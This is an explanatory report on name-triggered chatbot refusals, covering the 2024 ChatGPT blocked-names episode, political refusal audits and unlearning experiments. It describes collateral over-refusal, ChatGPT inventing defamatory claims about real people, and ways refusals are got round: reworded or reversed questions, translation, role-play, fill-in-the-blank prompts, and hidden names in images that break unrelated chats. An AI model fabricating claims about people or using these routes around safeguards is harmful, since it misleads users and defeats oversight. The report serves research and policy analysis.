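# Do refusals attached to a person's name survive rewording, translation and indirect reference?

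## What a name-triggered refusal is and where it can be placed

In a name-triggered refusal, a language model or chatbot declines to answer because the request, or the answer it would otherwise give, concerns a particular listed person. Developers often add these refusals after someone complains that a chatbot made up something damaging about them. The list holds the person's canonical name, meaning its standard form, but users may misspell it, write it in another alphabet, or ask about "the mayor" or "her brother" instead. Whether the refusal applies to the person or only to a string of letters depends largely on where in the system the developer has put it.

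### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token may be a whole common word or only a fragment of a rare surname. Changing one letter in a surname can change how the software splits it into tokens, so a misspelling that a person barely notices may give the model a quite different sequence. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) describes ChatGPT in similar terms and warns that the most likely words may not be the most accurate.

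The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training on a very large body of text sets the weights, and fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants. If the wanted answer is a refusal, the result is a trained refusal. A system prompt is text the developer puts ahead of the user's words in every conversation. The model reads the two together, and the system prompt does not change the weights.

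As a model runs, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for prompts about one person, subtracted the average for control prompts and prompts about other people, and treated the difference as that person's signature. If a similar signature appears when a question uses only a nickname, a refusal could be attached to it rather than to the spelling of the name. The paper is about machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material.

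### Five placements

The simplest placement is a string match on the user's input. Ordinary software compares the message with a list of names before the model receives it, and stops the conversation if it finds a match. A string match on the output runs the same comparison on the model's answer, so it triggers only when the answer contains a listed name, however the user worded the request. Both are name blocks, and neither interprets the text.

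A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the request, the answer or both and returns a verdict such as "concerns a listed person". Since it learns from examples, it can tolerate typos and paraphrase. But it also needs information about the person, and a small model may lack facts such as who the mayor of a little-known town is.

The developer can instead use the system prompt to tell the main model not to discuss certain people. The model can then recognize references to them using everything it has learned about language and the world, which is far more information than a string comparison uses. The weakness is that the rest of the conversation can also affect whether the model follows the instruction.

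Finally, the refusal can be trained into the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on questions about the person, with refusals as the answers. The model might learn to refuse questions about the person, or to refuse when a certain sequence of tokens appears in a certain kind of question, and its behavior on the training examples would be the same either way. Unlearning methods also change the weights, but the changed model may refuse, give a wrong answer, or have actually lost the knowledge. A test that counts only correct answers cannot distinguish these outcomes.

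Where a refusal is placed also determines which uses of the model it covers. A name block in a chat product may not apply to developers who call the same model directly, as the programmer Simon Willison noted of ChatGPT in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*. Removing information about a person from the model itself does not prevent it from using a web page about them that the chatbot fetches to answer a question.

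### Why developers block names

The natural remedy for a false claim is to correct it, but this is hard in a language model because there is no entry to edit. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that training spreads each piece of data's contribution diffusely over the weights, and that researchers are still working on ways to trace it. CNIL also points out that a model can generate a false claim that never appeared in its training data, using correlations it learned from other text. In that case there is no false document to delete.

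OpenAI gave a similar answer to Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked the company to stop ChatGPT giving a wrong date of birth for him and was told this was impossible. According to the complaint by his organisation, noyb, summarised in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could filter or block on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him. This is the complainant's account, but OpenAI's own wording in 2026 is similar. The company promises to consider a correction request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". A name block, by comparison, requires a few lines of code and a list.

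In the United States, the legal pressure comes from libel law. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh argued that a company may meet the "actual malice" standard (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is) if it has been notified of a particular fabrication and refused to act. He worked out a remedy, which he called "notice-and-blocking", in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Once the person complains, the company adds the false assertion to a table, and software checks the model's output against the table and removes matches, leaving the model itself unchanged. Volokh expected the filter to block some innocent mentions of the person and miss some rewordings of the falsehood, but he thought this tolerable because the law would require only reasonable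 steps. He proposed blocking a specific assertion about a person, which is much narrower than blocking the person's name.

In reply to the worry about evasion, he also argued that most damage to a reputation comes from people who simply look up the name, and that people who deliberately get round a filter will know the result is unreliable. That seems right about deliberate evasion, but it does not cover the neighbour who cannot spell the surname or the one who asks in Polish. They are not trying to get round the filter and have no reason to distrust the answer.

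European law starts from personal data instead of reputation. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased by whoever controls it. In the UK text, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces under the same title, the grounds include that the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground remains. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists freedom of expression and information among the exceptions in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. Someone whom a chatbot has slandered would presumably rather have the claim corrected, which is a separate right under Article 16. But a European taskforce observed in 2024 that OpenAI suggests users "shift from rectification to erasure" where correction is not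 feasible, as quoted in GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. OpenAI now takes erasure requests through a form, described in its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Applicants supply the details that appear in responses, such as a name or phone number, with links to the chats concerned, and OpenAI weighs accuracy, public interest and other factors. The page does not explain how OpenAI then keeps the information out of responses.

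It is disputed whether blocking satisfies the right to erasure. CNIL accepts that the right applies to models from which someone can extract personal data, and it lets developers weigh the cost of complying. It calls retraining expensive and delicate, and filters imperfect. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to blacklists of people who have exercised their rights. noyb's second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argues that hiding a falsehood from users is not enough, because the GDPR covers data that a company holds internally as well as data that it shows. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the complaint is now with the Irish regulator. The dispute also matters in practice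 because an indirect reference might still reach whatever stays in the model behind a block.

### Working out who is meant

Most chatbot refusals concern dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. The danger lies in what the user asks for, so it remains when the request is reworded or translated. A name-triggered refusal depends instead on who the request is about. Asking what somebody went to prison for is harmless, and a chatbot should answer that question about thousands of people, even if it refuses to answer it about one. The system therefore has to work out who is meant, which may require facts that aren't in the request, such as who holds an office this year.

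Take an invented case. A chatbot has been telling people that Nora Velbrick, mayor of a small town called Tarn Hollow, went to prison for stealing from the library fund. (Brian Hood, a real Australian mayor, was the subject of false ChatGPT claims in 2023.) The developer puts "Nora Velbrick" on its list. Eight kinds of request can then come in:

- A direct question gives her name and asks about her record.
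- A reworded question keeps the name and changes everything else, for instance by asking for a short biography.
- A misspelling turns her into "Norah Velbrik".
- A translation within the Latin script may also alter the name. In Polish, "about Nora Velbrick" becomes "o Norze Velbrick".
- A transliteration puts her name into another alphabet, as in the Cyrillic "Нора Велбрик".
- A description mentions only "the mayor of Tarn Hollow".
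- A role-play request asks for the same information as part of a piece of fiction.
- A multi-turn conversation spreads the reference over several messages, so that the last one asks only about "her".

The description and the last message of the multi-turn conversation are indirect references, meaning they identify a person without using the canonical name. The table shows what each placement could catch if it worked as well as its design allows.

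| Request | Input match | Output match | Classifier | System prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Yes | If the answer prints her name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded, name kept | Yes | If the answer prints her name | Yes | Yes | If the refusal extends past the phrasings in training |
| Misspelling | Only if the list has that spelling | If the answer prints the correct spelling | If it tolerates typos | If the model recognises the name | If the model recognises the name |
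| Translation, Latin script | Not if the name changes form | If the answer prints the listed form | If it handles the language | Yes | If the refusal carries over between languages |
| Transliteration | No | Only if the answer uses Latin letters | If it handles the script | If the model links the two spellings | If the model links the two spellings |
| Description | No | If the answer prints her name | If it has the fact that she is mayor | If the model or the instruction supplies that fact | If the model links the office to her |
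| Role-play | If the request names her | If the fiction names her | Yes | If the instruction outweighs the role | If the refusal holds inside fiction |
| Multi-turn | If any message names her | If any answer names her | If it reads the whole conversation | If the model keeps track of who "she" is | If the model keeps track of who "she" is |

Although the output match only compares strings, it can catch indirect references. A user who asks who the mayor of Tarn Hollow is has not typed a listed name, but the reply will probably contain one and be blocked. A reply that never names her, such as "She served two years", goes through.

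In principle, the classifier, the system prompt and the weights can each catch all eight, but how often they do has to be measured. The description "the mayor of Tarn Hollow" shows why one should not assume much. If the model has never connected Velbrick with her office, the description cannot bring out stored knowledge about her, but the model may still invent a crime for the mayor, and everyone in the town will know whom that means. If the developer lists the office too and Velbrick loses the next election, the refusal will apply to her successor, who did not request it.

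### Two errors and a score

A name-triggered refusal can miss a reference, so that the chatbot answers about the listed person, or cause a collateral refusal, where the chatbot declines to discuss someone or something the developer did not mean to cover. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the developer lists only the surname, the input match catches "o Norze Velbrick" but also blocks questions about her brother and any unrelated Velbrick. Even listing the full name can block questions about other people who share it. CNIL recommends that developers anticipate this problem by telling people what further information would help to identify them, but a string match cannot use that information.

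Whether a refusal counts as collateral depends on what the developer meant to cover. Refusing to discuss Velbrick's road budget would be an error under Volokh's scheme, which covers only the prison story, but intended under a name block that covers the whole person.

For missed references, a raw count misleads, because some kinds of question bring out little even from a model with no refusal in place. The recovery rate is the share of test questions that still bring out information about the listed person. The suppression score compares two such rates for one type of question:

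suppression score = 1 − (recovery with the refusal in place ÷ recovery without it)

A score of 1 means full suppression and 0 means none. The same formula works for unlearning, with the treated model in place of the refusal. Mahmood and colleagues put nine types of question to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after applying their unlearning method. They measured recovery, so their figures do not separate refusals from wrong answers or missing knowledge. When the question used only an alias, recovery fell from 88.89% to 22.47%, for a score of 1 − 22.47/88.89, or about 0.75. When the question masked the name, recovery fell from 40.00% to 21.67%, for a score of about 0.46. Recovery after treatment was nearly the same for both types, but the score was lower for masked names because recovery from the untreated model was less than half as high. With OPT-OUT, another unlearning method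 in the same comparison, recovery on masked names rose from 40.00% to 45.45%, which makes the score negative, at about −0.14.

A model that refused every question about everybody would score a perfect 1, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of collateral refusal. Unlearning researchers usually measure this by dividing their test material into a forget set, which covers the people or facts the model should stop answering about, and a retain set, which covers those it should still answer about. The harder cases in a retain set are people closely associated with the forgotten person. Mahmood and colleagues report that their method could also suppress related musicians whom they had not asked the model to forget.

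## What has been observed in public chatbots

The best-known name-triggered refusals come from ChatGPT, which in late 2024 broke off with an error message whenever one of a handful of names came up. OpenAI did not describe the software responsible, so outside accounts of it rely on tests by journalists and users and on two short company statements. Researchers have also counted refusals in larger audits, mostly using questions about politicians and elections, but the reasons for those refusals are harder to determine.

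### Brian Hood's complaint

In 2005 Brian Hood was in charge of finance at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank, when he found out that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported the bribery, and nearly ten years of court proceedings followed. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, and members of the public were telling him that ChatGPT named him among the guilty. The chatbot said he had spent 30 months in jail. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that some paragraphs of the answers were entirely correct, down to the names and dates, and that the mixture of truth and error disturbed him.

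Accounts differ on whether Hood sued. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), he said he might sue if OpenAI did not correct the claims. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, whose article Willison was summarising, refers to Hood's "defamation lawsuit" but says in the next sentence that Hood threatened to sue. Edwards writes that Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and that the dispute ended in April 2023 because the company agreed within that period to filter the false claims. Willison calls this an out-of-court settlement.

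Hood gives a different account. His lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the first formal step towards a defamation claim. The company ignored it, and after several reminders sent what he describes as an aggressive reply that relied on a small disclaimer on its website. He gave up because a case in the Supreme Court would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, and he mentions no settlement. In *Test case tanks*, Derek Wilding, a media researcher in Sydney, also cites the difficulty of fighting a company based in the US and of proving that anyone beyond the first user had seen the chatbot's claim. The Courier refers to a dropped lawsuit, but none of these accounts describes a case reaching court, so Hood most likely threatened to sue and never did.

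According to The Courier, OpenAI responded to the false claim about Hood by changing the updated version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly and the older version to return an error when someone asked about his past. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's answer to Max Schrems that it could block information but not correct it. The two are compatible if the newer model had better information about the bribery case and OpenAI made no correction specific to Hood. Wilding confirms only that "ChatGPT 4.0" no longer produced the false account.

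The error message persisted for more than a year. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader posted about it roughly a month after Hood's threat. Edwards encountered it in mid-2023, and Hood's name still stopped the chatbot in December 2024.

### Six names in late 2024

Reddit users began asking about another name, "David Mayer", on 26 November 2024. The question spread over the following weekend, and people found more names that had the same effect. The list came to six: Hood, Mayer, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that, for the three names it tested, ChatGPT typically replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat if the name appeared anywhere in a message, even mid-conversation.

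The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) quotes two statements from OpenAI. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy, and later that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", meaning Mayer's. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, reported that by 3 December the chatbot could say "David Mayer" again but the other five names still produced the error. If Mayer's name was flagged by mistake, OpenAI presumably had a tool for flagging names and had flagged the others on purpose. OpenAI did not respond when Ars Technica asked about the other names.

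The block on the name of Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, probably stems from a sexual harassment claim that ChatGPT made up about him in 2023. The claim was set on a trip to Alaska with students of a law school where he has never taught, and ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that does not exist. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, says that he wrote about the fabrication but did not sue, that OpenAI never contacted him, and that he assumed the company would correct the problem. Instead, his name produced an error for more than a year.

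Techdirt reports that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, posted on X in 2023 about using the GDPR's right to be forgotten to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by adding his name to a list of blocked names. This would match what OpenAI told Schrems, but nobody has confirmed it.

It is unclear why Zittrain's and Faber's names were blocked. Zittrain, who teaches at Harvard, had neither threatened OpenAI nor asked it to block his name, according to Techdirt, and seems to have no idea why it did. Some people noticed that the New York Times cites work by both Zittrain and Turley in its copyright suit against OpenAI. But when 404 Media entered the names of other Times writers whose work the suit cites, ChatGPT answered normally, which makes the suit an unlikely explanation. For Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, the only explanation Techdirt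 offers is possibly another GDPR request.

It is not clear which David Mayer the tool had flagged. Many people online proposed David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, but he told the Guardian that he had made no request. Another candidate is a theatre historian at the University of Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias, and as a result the professor spent his last years dealing with restrictions on his travel and communications. If he was the one ChatGPT's tool flagged, the same name had caused problems in two unrelated systems.

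Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. Ars Technica tried his name and found that ChatGPT did not block it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that a state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* connects the blocked names with defamation lawsuits, but none of the six people whose names were blocked is known to have sued. Public complaint seems to predict a block better than litigation does, though it doesn't account for Zittrain and Faber.

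Techdirt objected to Edwards's claim to know why the names were on the list. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dates from the end of the Hood dispute, that it is meant to stop ChatGPT from making up false information about people, and that OpenAI had not contradicted him. His explanation is well supported for Hood, where the timing fits, and probably for Turley. He extends it from those cases to the other names, and the lack of a denial from OpenAI is weak evidence that he is right.

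The most recent dated test appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Turley was and got the same error each time. Whether the blocks remain in 2026 is unclear. The group suspected political bias because the chatbot wrote at length about Nina Jankowicz, who has long opposed Turley in arguments over free speech. One comparison is weak evidence of bias, especially since the blocked names also include those of an Australian whistleblower and an Italian privacy lawyer. Turley does not think the block was retaliation for his criticism of Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

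### Where the block sat

The reports best fit a string match on the output, one of the five places where a developer can put a name-triggered refusal. The Wall Street Journal reported that when users asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT started to answer, stopped partway and deleted the text it had already displayed. A string match on the user's message would have acted before any answer began, since the name was in the question. A model following a trained refusal or a system prompt would have declined in its own words.

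In two reported cases, the question did not contain the name in its normal form. 404 Media reports that a request to read "David Mayer" written backwards also ended in the error. In an Atlantic article quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Zittrain says that ChatGPT broke down on any "question for which my name is the answer". As with the question of who the mayor of Tarn Hollow is, a filter that looked for the name in the input would have found no match.

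The names also had no effect in OpenAI's API, which lets developers call its models directly, or in the Playground, its test site for developers. If those services ran the same model as the chatbot, the refusal cannot have come from the model's weights.

The table sets each observation against what each placement would produce by itself.

| Observation | Input match | Output match | Classifier | System prompt | Weights |
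|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deleted an answer it had begun | No | Yes | If it reads the answer | No | No |
| A request to read the reversed name failed | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Questions with the answer "Jonathan Zittrain" failed | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| The names worked in the API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the model was the same |

A classifier that reads the answer is consistent with every row. But mentions of any David Mayer set off the block, whereas a classifier trained to detect one particular person should have let at least some of the others through. Edwards also describes the block as a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

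Whether the input was also checked for the name is less certain. 404 Media reported that the name could be anywhere in the prompt, which might suggest that it was. But a chatbot usually repeats the name of a person it is asked about, so checking only the output would give nearly the same result. A question that contains the name but has an answer that does not could distinguish the two, but the reports by Ars Technica, 404 Media and The Wall Street Journal do not include such a test.

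ChatGPT's own explanations don't help identify the cause. When Cuthbertson asked why it had been unable to write Mayer's name, it mentioned "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". A model has no access to software that acts on its text afterwards, so an answer like this is a plausible guess based on general knowledge.

### Altered names

If the block worked by matching the name in the chatbot's output, a question that misspelled it as "Zitrain" would probably still have failed, while a reply in Russian, with the name in Cyrillic letters, would have got through. The same three reports don't describe any test with a misspelled or transliterated name.

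The evidence is sparse. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* says that users tried writing the name in other formats and uploading screenshots, without success. A filter matching the exact string would produce this result if the model worked out the name and then printed it normally. The Wall Street Journal, however, notes that ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild" while "David Mayer" was still blocked. His full name contains the blocked string, but the short form does not. The newspaper takes this as a sign that he was not the man OpenAI had in mind. That may be right, but a string match would have let the short form through even if he had been, provided the answer also used the short form.

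Cuthbertson's article gives one of the blocked names as "Brian Hoods", which may be a typo. If he did test that spelling, the result would suggest that the software searched for "Brian Hood" inside longer strings, and so would miss the name if a letter in the middle were changed.

### People the block was not for

The most obvious collateral refusals affected people who shared a blocked name. Edwards guesses that hundreds or even thousands of people are called David Mayer, and points out that a teacher with one in the class could not get ChatGPT to sort the class list. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who entered "David Mayer" as their name in the chatbot's settings and found that it would not acknowledge the name. A string match cannot tell people with the same name apart. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that the underlying problem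 is how to make shared names unique.

The block also let outsiders interrupt other people's chats, even chats unrelated to the name. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type into a picture of an equation. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, the chat stopped, and the user might have had no idea why. Edwards suggests that a website's owner could similarly add a blocked name to the text of a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

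Refusals also affect the people whose names trigger them. Turley complains that a person can be "seen falsely as a felon or be unseen entirely". In Hood's case, both would hide the fact that he was the whistleblower. The harm depends on how many people rely on chatbots to look others up. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) puts daily use at roughly 25 percent of American adults, for information gathering among other purposes, and notes that journalists and election officials increasingly use chatbots for research. An error message is better than a biography that invents a prison sentence, but it could still matter to a mayor seeking re-election.

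Volokh's narrower proposal, to block a specific false assertion, would have avoided most of these problems. ChatGPT could have sorted the class list and described Hood's part in exposing the bribery, with only the claim that he went to jail blocked. Such a filter would have been harder to build, though, because a false claim can be worded in many more ways than a name.

### Counting refusals about politicians

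None of these tests produced a refusal rate. Audits of political questions do report refusal rates, some of them across many languages, but the refusals they count have more possible causes. A chatbot may refuse because of the person, the topic, or the kind of text requested.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) is the study most relevant to refusals attached to names. The researchers asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia for information about a broad range of political figures, in all six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished hard censorship, meaning refusals, error messages and canned denials, from soft censorship, meaning answers that omit or play down key elements. Both kinds were widespread and mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience, but they rarely occurred together.

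A count of refusals alone would therefore make some models look more open than they are. But soft censorship is difficult to interpret, because a model that leaves out a politician's conviction may be suppressing it or may never have learned it. Hard censorship is also ambiguous, because the category includes both ChatGPT's error message about Hood and a polite refusal by a model fine-tuned to refuse.

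The tailoring to a domestic audience could work in two ways. A provider's restrictions could cover the politicians that audience cares about, in every language, or they could apply mainly to questions in the audience's language. Asking in another language would get round a refusal about a given person only in the second case.

Older evidence suggests that restrictions can weaken from one language to another, though it concerns a topic, not a person. An early investigation by the non-profit AI Forensics found factual errors in 30% of the answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave to simple election questions. After this and a further investigation, and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google added what AI Forensics' *Chatbots* calls "moderation layers", which made their chatbots refuse questions about elections. AI Forensics published a test of these layers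 in July 2024, which Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) described in an academic paper. The test covered Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in ten languages, with questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections.

AI Forensics found that Gemini's moderation layer caught 98% of the election prompts and Copilot's caught only 50%, while the web version of ChatGPT showed no extra moderation for elections. It also found significant differences between languages. Two companies tried the same thing at about the same time with very different results, so the type of safeguard is a poor guide to how well it will work. "Election" is also a much vaguer trigger than "Jonathan Turley", so Copilot's figure should not be used to estimate how often a name block fails. Gemini's high rate also had a drawback, because a chatbot that refuses nearly every election question also refuses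 the harmless ones.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the most recent audit, used the same requests for different governments and leaders. The Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested 10 commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Its seven questions, all in English and from a user in Australia, included requests for a critical pamphlet, a limerick and reasons to join a protest. They covered five countries that restrict criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that allow it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

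When asked for politically critical material, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive countries and 34% for the restrictive ones. For example, *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The task was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the target.

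These refusals therefore depend on who the request is about, but they are partial. The models still complied with 66% of requests about the restrictive countries, compared with 86% for the others. If the permissive countries are treated as the baseline, the formula for the suppression score gives 1 − 66/86, or about 0.23. This comparison is loose because the two rates concern different people and the requests were for criticism, not information. A model that refuses to write a pamphlet about the Thai king may still explain who he is. The published figures also do not show whether the leader's name, the office or the country caused the difference.

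The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the difference. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, and that the companies might have weighed legal risks. Either could produce the same refusals, but a company could remove a deliberate rule much more easily than a learned bias. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the refusals came from American models responding to users outside the countries concerned, which is why the Board speaks of "censorship-by-proxy".

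A separate study by researchers at American universities, described in the same Associated Press article, did vary the language. It found that governments can influence US-built models through their non-English training text. The study concerned slanted answers, not refusals. A user who switches languages to avoid a refusal may therefore get a less reliable reply than the one the chatbot withheld, and be unable to tell.

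Outsiders could test ChatGPT's name blocks by putting the same name to the chatbot, which had the block, and to the API, which did not. Anyone who had done this for a few hundred questions about Turley could have calculated a suppression score and checked whether the model still produced the Alaska story. The political audits have no such comparison. When Claude declines to criticise a crown prince, nobody outside the company can put the request to an otherwise identical Claude without the refusal, so the audit cannot establish what the model would have written or which mechanism stopped it. Researchers who add a refusal to a model themselves have both versions and can ask them the same questions.

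## Experiments on direct and reworded questions about listed people

Researchers measure how far a refusal reaches by modifying a copy of a model with downloadable weights so that it refuses questions about certain people, then comparing it with the original. Most of these experiments come from research on unlearning, which usually scores an answer by whether it contains the right fact. That score alone can't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer or a real loss of knowledge.

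### Refusals that contain the name

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, came closest to reproducing a developer's list of blocked names. To build their dataset, RETURN, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages. A refusal proves little if the model couldn't have answered anyway, so they first tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the questions and kept only the 466 people about whom it got at least 80% right. A tenth of these, about 47 people, went into the forget set and the rest into the retain set.

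Earlier researchers trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people the models were meant to forget. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained this way also refuses questions about people it should still discuss. In their explanation, the model does not learn from "I don't know" whose information it should protect. They therefore fine-tuned the model to name the person when it refuses, using 100 templates such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about NAME".

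They also made extra training questions by swapping names. They changed "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" to ask about the comedian Darrell Hammond, who is on the protected list, and trained the model to respond with a refusal that names Hammond. They made the same kind of swap for people in the retain set, such as changing a question about the film producer Ceán Chaffin's awards to ask about the musician Brian Eno, but trained the model to give the original model's answer. After enough of these swaps, the same sentence leads to a refusal with one name in it and an ordinary answer with another. This should teach the model to attend to the name, but it gives the model no practice in recognising Hammond when the name is missing.

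The researchers trained the model on half of each person's questions and tested it on the other half. The forget score is the suppression score multiplied by 100, with the share of correct answers as the recovery rate. The retain score is the model's accuracy on people who are not on the list after training, as a percentage of its accuracy on them before. The researchers tried to protect the retain set in two ways, either by training the model on correct answers about those people or by penalising it when its next-token probabilities differed from the original model's.

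| Refusal used in training | Training on other people | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | None | 96.46 | 3.16 |
| With the name, plus swaps | None | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| "I don't know" | Correct answers | 89.65 | 60.58 |
| With the name, plus swaps | Correct answers | 81.06 | 76.25 |
| "I don't know" | Original model's probabilities | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| With the name, plus swaps | Original model's probabilities | 93.69 | 67.82 |

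Including a person's name in the refusal does not limit refusals to the people on the list. Without any training on unlisted people, the model gave almost no correct answers about anyone. With the penalty, it reached a suppression score of about 0.94 on new questions but lost nearly a third of its correct answers about unlisted people. Liu and colleagues had split the 466 people into two groups, so the unlisted people had no particular connection to the listed ones. The retain score counts only correct answers, so the model may have answered some of the lost questions wrongly rather than refusing them.

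When the researchers trained on correct answers about other people, removing the name swaps cut the forget score from 81.06 to 70.71. When they used the penalty instead, removing the swaps left the forget score about the same and lowered the retain score by 4 points.

Refusals were harder to confine to the listed people when the list was short. The retain score was 28.46 when the forget set was 1% of the 466 people, or about five, and 71.32 when it was 20%. The forget score stayed above 93 throughout. The low retain score for short lists is probably due to the training data, which had only as many examples about other people as about protected ones. A company could use more examples about other people, and it would need far more for a list as short as the known list of names that ChatGPT refused, which had only six people on it.

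Liu and colleagues report no test with aliases or translations. The refusals in their work also cover everything about a person, even nationality, and they list the lack of finer control as a limitation.

### Altered questions and unfinished sentences

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests a wider range of rewordings, using a benchmark built around 200 of the world's most famous people. Each unlearning method starts with only the model, the person's name and perhaps a short description. For refusal tuning, the model generated questions about the person, and the researchers fine-tuned it to answer all of them with "I do not know the answer." They applied each method to one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people.

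The benchmark has 2,879 plain questions, 6,984 altered questions and 3,268 sentences from Wikipedia with a fact blanked out for the model to fill in. The nine types of alteration are:

- an instruction to answer, placed before the question;
- affirmative wording placed after it;
- a role for the model to play, such as a historian or scientist;
- multiple-choice options;
- a reversed question, to which the listed person is the answer;
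- synonyms for key terms, including aliases for people;
- background information about the person;
- an example question that already has its answer;
- translation into French, German or Spanish.

Jin and colleagues scored each reply by its overlap with the correct answer, which is roughly the percentage of the answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. Refusal tuning on Llama 3 lowered this score from 76.4 to 13.4 on plain questions and from 77.7 to 22.8 on altered ones, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on unfinished sentences. If overlap is used as a proxy for recovery, the suppression scores are 0.82 for plain questions, 0.71 for altered ones and 0.15 for unfinished sentences.

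Rewording the question thus weakened the refusal somewhat, and dropping the question format removed nearly all of it. The model had been trained to refuse only questions, not fill-in-the-blank sentences, even when both were about the same person, such as Stephen King. Its knowledge of these people seems to have survived more or less intact. The researchers measured how improbable a score the model assigned to passages about each person, which should rise if the model has lost that knowledge. The figure was 222.7 after refusal tuning, slightly below the untreated model's 226.7.

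Four types of alteration were effective at bringing back information across the methods that Jin and colleagues compared: the instruction placed before the question, the affirmative wording after it, multiple choice, and the reversed question. Role-play, aliases and translation were not among them. The first two add a little text but leave the question unchanged, so a refusal can fail even when the prompt contains both the name and the original question.

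The table shows the results for several methods as suppression scores. Its last column gives the loss on plain questions about neighbouring facts, which the model should still answer. If King is the listed person, the model should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. "Light" refusal tuning uses LoRA, which needs less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to make its old answers less likely, without giving it replacements.

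| Model and method | Questions | Altered questions | Unfinished sentences | Neighbouring score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal tuning | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Llama 3, light refusal tuning | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 13% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 18% |
| Llama 3, instruction only | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Phi-3, refusal tuning | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0% |
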